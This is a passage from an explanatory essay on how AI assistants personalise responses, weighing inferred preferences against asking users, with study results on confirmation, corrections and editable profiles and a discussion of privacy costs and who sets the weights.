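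In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) tested a research assistant that uses both confirmation and an editable profile. Their system, MyScholarQA, infers a researcher's knowledge, interests and style from papers they select, and cites passages to support each inference. The researcher can edit or switch off any inference. When they ask a question, the system suggests ways to tailor its report, such as adding a section on metrics, and writes the report after they approve or change the suggestions.

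All five people in a first study preferred the tailored reports to ordinary ones, but they liked suggestions based on their profile about as much as generic suggestions. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from letting people choose what the report would cover, which a system can do without inferring anything about them.

In later interviews, 21 researchers found 73% of the profiles, suggestions and reports satisfactory. Among other faults, some profiles overstated the person's expertise. When Balepur and colleagues had language models predict these ratings, the models never did better than always guessing the most common rating. This result is a reason to be cautious about any test of personalisation that relies on simulated users, including REVOIR's.

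Confirmation works badly if people agree too easily. The Excel users who followed bad advice seemed to confirm it, and a patient might say yes to "Shall I keep this simple?" out of politeness. A system should therefore not treat one "yes" as proof of a lasting preference.

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison of a combined approach with each of its parts. The study simulated 40 people who wanted help with household objects and 20 who were shopping online. One agent could ask before acting, one learned only from corrections after a mistake, one did both, and one had no memory. The researchers tested each agent on new tasks without feedback, then changed the users' preferences, let the agents learn again, and repeated the test.

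| Tasks done correctly | Household, before the change | Household, after | Shopping, before the change | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Asking only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

Combining questions with corrections did best throughout, but its lead over corrections alone was only 0.5 to 3.4 percentage points. It helped most earlier, while the agents were still learning, because asking prevented many of the first mistakes.

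Asking alone failed in the household tasks after preferences changed, and did worse than having no memory. Once the agent had stored an answer, it no longer saw any ambiguity and stopped asking, even though the answer was out of date. Liang and colleagues also analyse this mathematically. Suppose preferences change K times over T tasks, a fraction γ of the tasks are ambiguous, and the agent asks up to k questions about each ambiguous task, each with m equally informative answers. The expected number of mistakes then grows no faster than

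K + γT / mᵏ.

Corrections limit the first term to about one mistake per change. Questions reduce the second, which halves with each additional yes-or-no question.

The simulated users in this experiment corrected the agent in words, for example by saying which drink they now preferred, so the results may not apply to a system that monitors changes in typing speed or other behaviour. ExPerT is closer to such a system, and after ten ratings its inferences about people's expertise worked almost as well for them as the expertise they stated themselves.

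A system that infers only within a session has a different weakness, because it has to make the same guess again in every conversation, while an answer from the user could last for ten conversations. But a wrong guess about the father's scan disappears when the conversation ends. A system that keeps a history can limit the damage by checking whether that history applies to the current conversation. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) includes instructions for a model to label each past conversation "apply" or "suppress" before it answers.

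An editable profile is easier to check if users can see where each entry came from. Monteiro and colleagues linked every inference to the messages behind it and gave it scores for confidence and sensitivity. In their sick-leave example, the user mentions that she can still send a client some work that night. The system infers that she may feel pressure to work while ill, with 78% confidence and a sensitivity of 84%. A chatbot could use such scores to decide which entries to ask about, which to show for editing and which to discard.

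### Whose costs count

The rule adds privacy exposure to the user's time as if both were measured in the same unit. Answering a question takes a few seconds, while exposure may do no harm or may lead to someone losing a job years later. Facts that seem harmless alone can also be revealing in combination, so the privacy risk of one more answer depends on what the provider already has.

A precise value is not always necessary. At 70% confidence, asking is better than guessing as long as the added exposure counts for less than 0.1, or half the trouble of answering the question. A user may be able to make that comparison without putting a number on her privacy. For very sensitive facts, a fixed limit is more sensible than weighing the exposure case by case. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that organisations could rule out some uses of data in every context, such as sharing information about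 a person's sex life with third parties. The rule would then apply only to the remaining options.

A disclosure may also expose someone else. When the daughter says that the scan is her father's, she gets a better answer, but the provider learns about his heart. A calculation that counts only the effects on her would ignore his exposure. *Vision* (2026), a paper on proactive assistants, suggests keeping each affected person's preferences separate and asking that person directly when a preference is missing. A chatbot usually has no way to ask the father, but it can use the fact for one answer without storing it.

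The provider normally chooses the weights, and even a simple score can rest on a strong, unstated assumption about them. *PACT* (2026), a paper on robots that help people with tasks, divides accuracy by one plus the average number of questions per step. A robot that asks one question at every step and is always right scores 0.5, while one that never asks and is right 60% of the time scores 0.6. That ranking may suit someone who hates interruptions, but not a patient asking about her medication.

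OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how its models should behave. In the version that *SpecEval* (2025) quotes, the general default is for the assistant to weigh the downsides of a wrong assumption against those of asking. It should usually attempt an answer and say what further information would help, unless a mistake would be too serious or the request is too unclear. The downsides listed include demands on the user's time, computing costs and actions that are hard to reverse, but not privacy exposure.

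A provider that earns money from advertising may also benefit from the information it gets by asking questions. If it sets the value for exposure to zero, the penalty for asking about an anxiety disorder falls from 0.4 to 0.2, and at 70% confidence the chatbot will ask.

Users would be better protected if they could set the weights themselves. REVOIR lets users set their own penalties for questions, and *Vision* proposes a limit on how many questions an assistant may ask. Such controls help only if the provider includes them in the product, and Microsoft left out Lumière's adjustable threshold.
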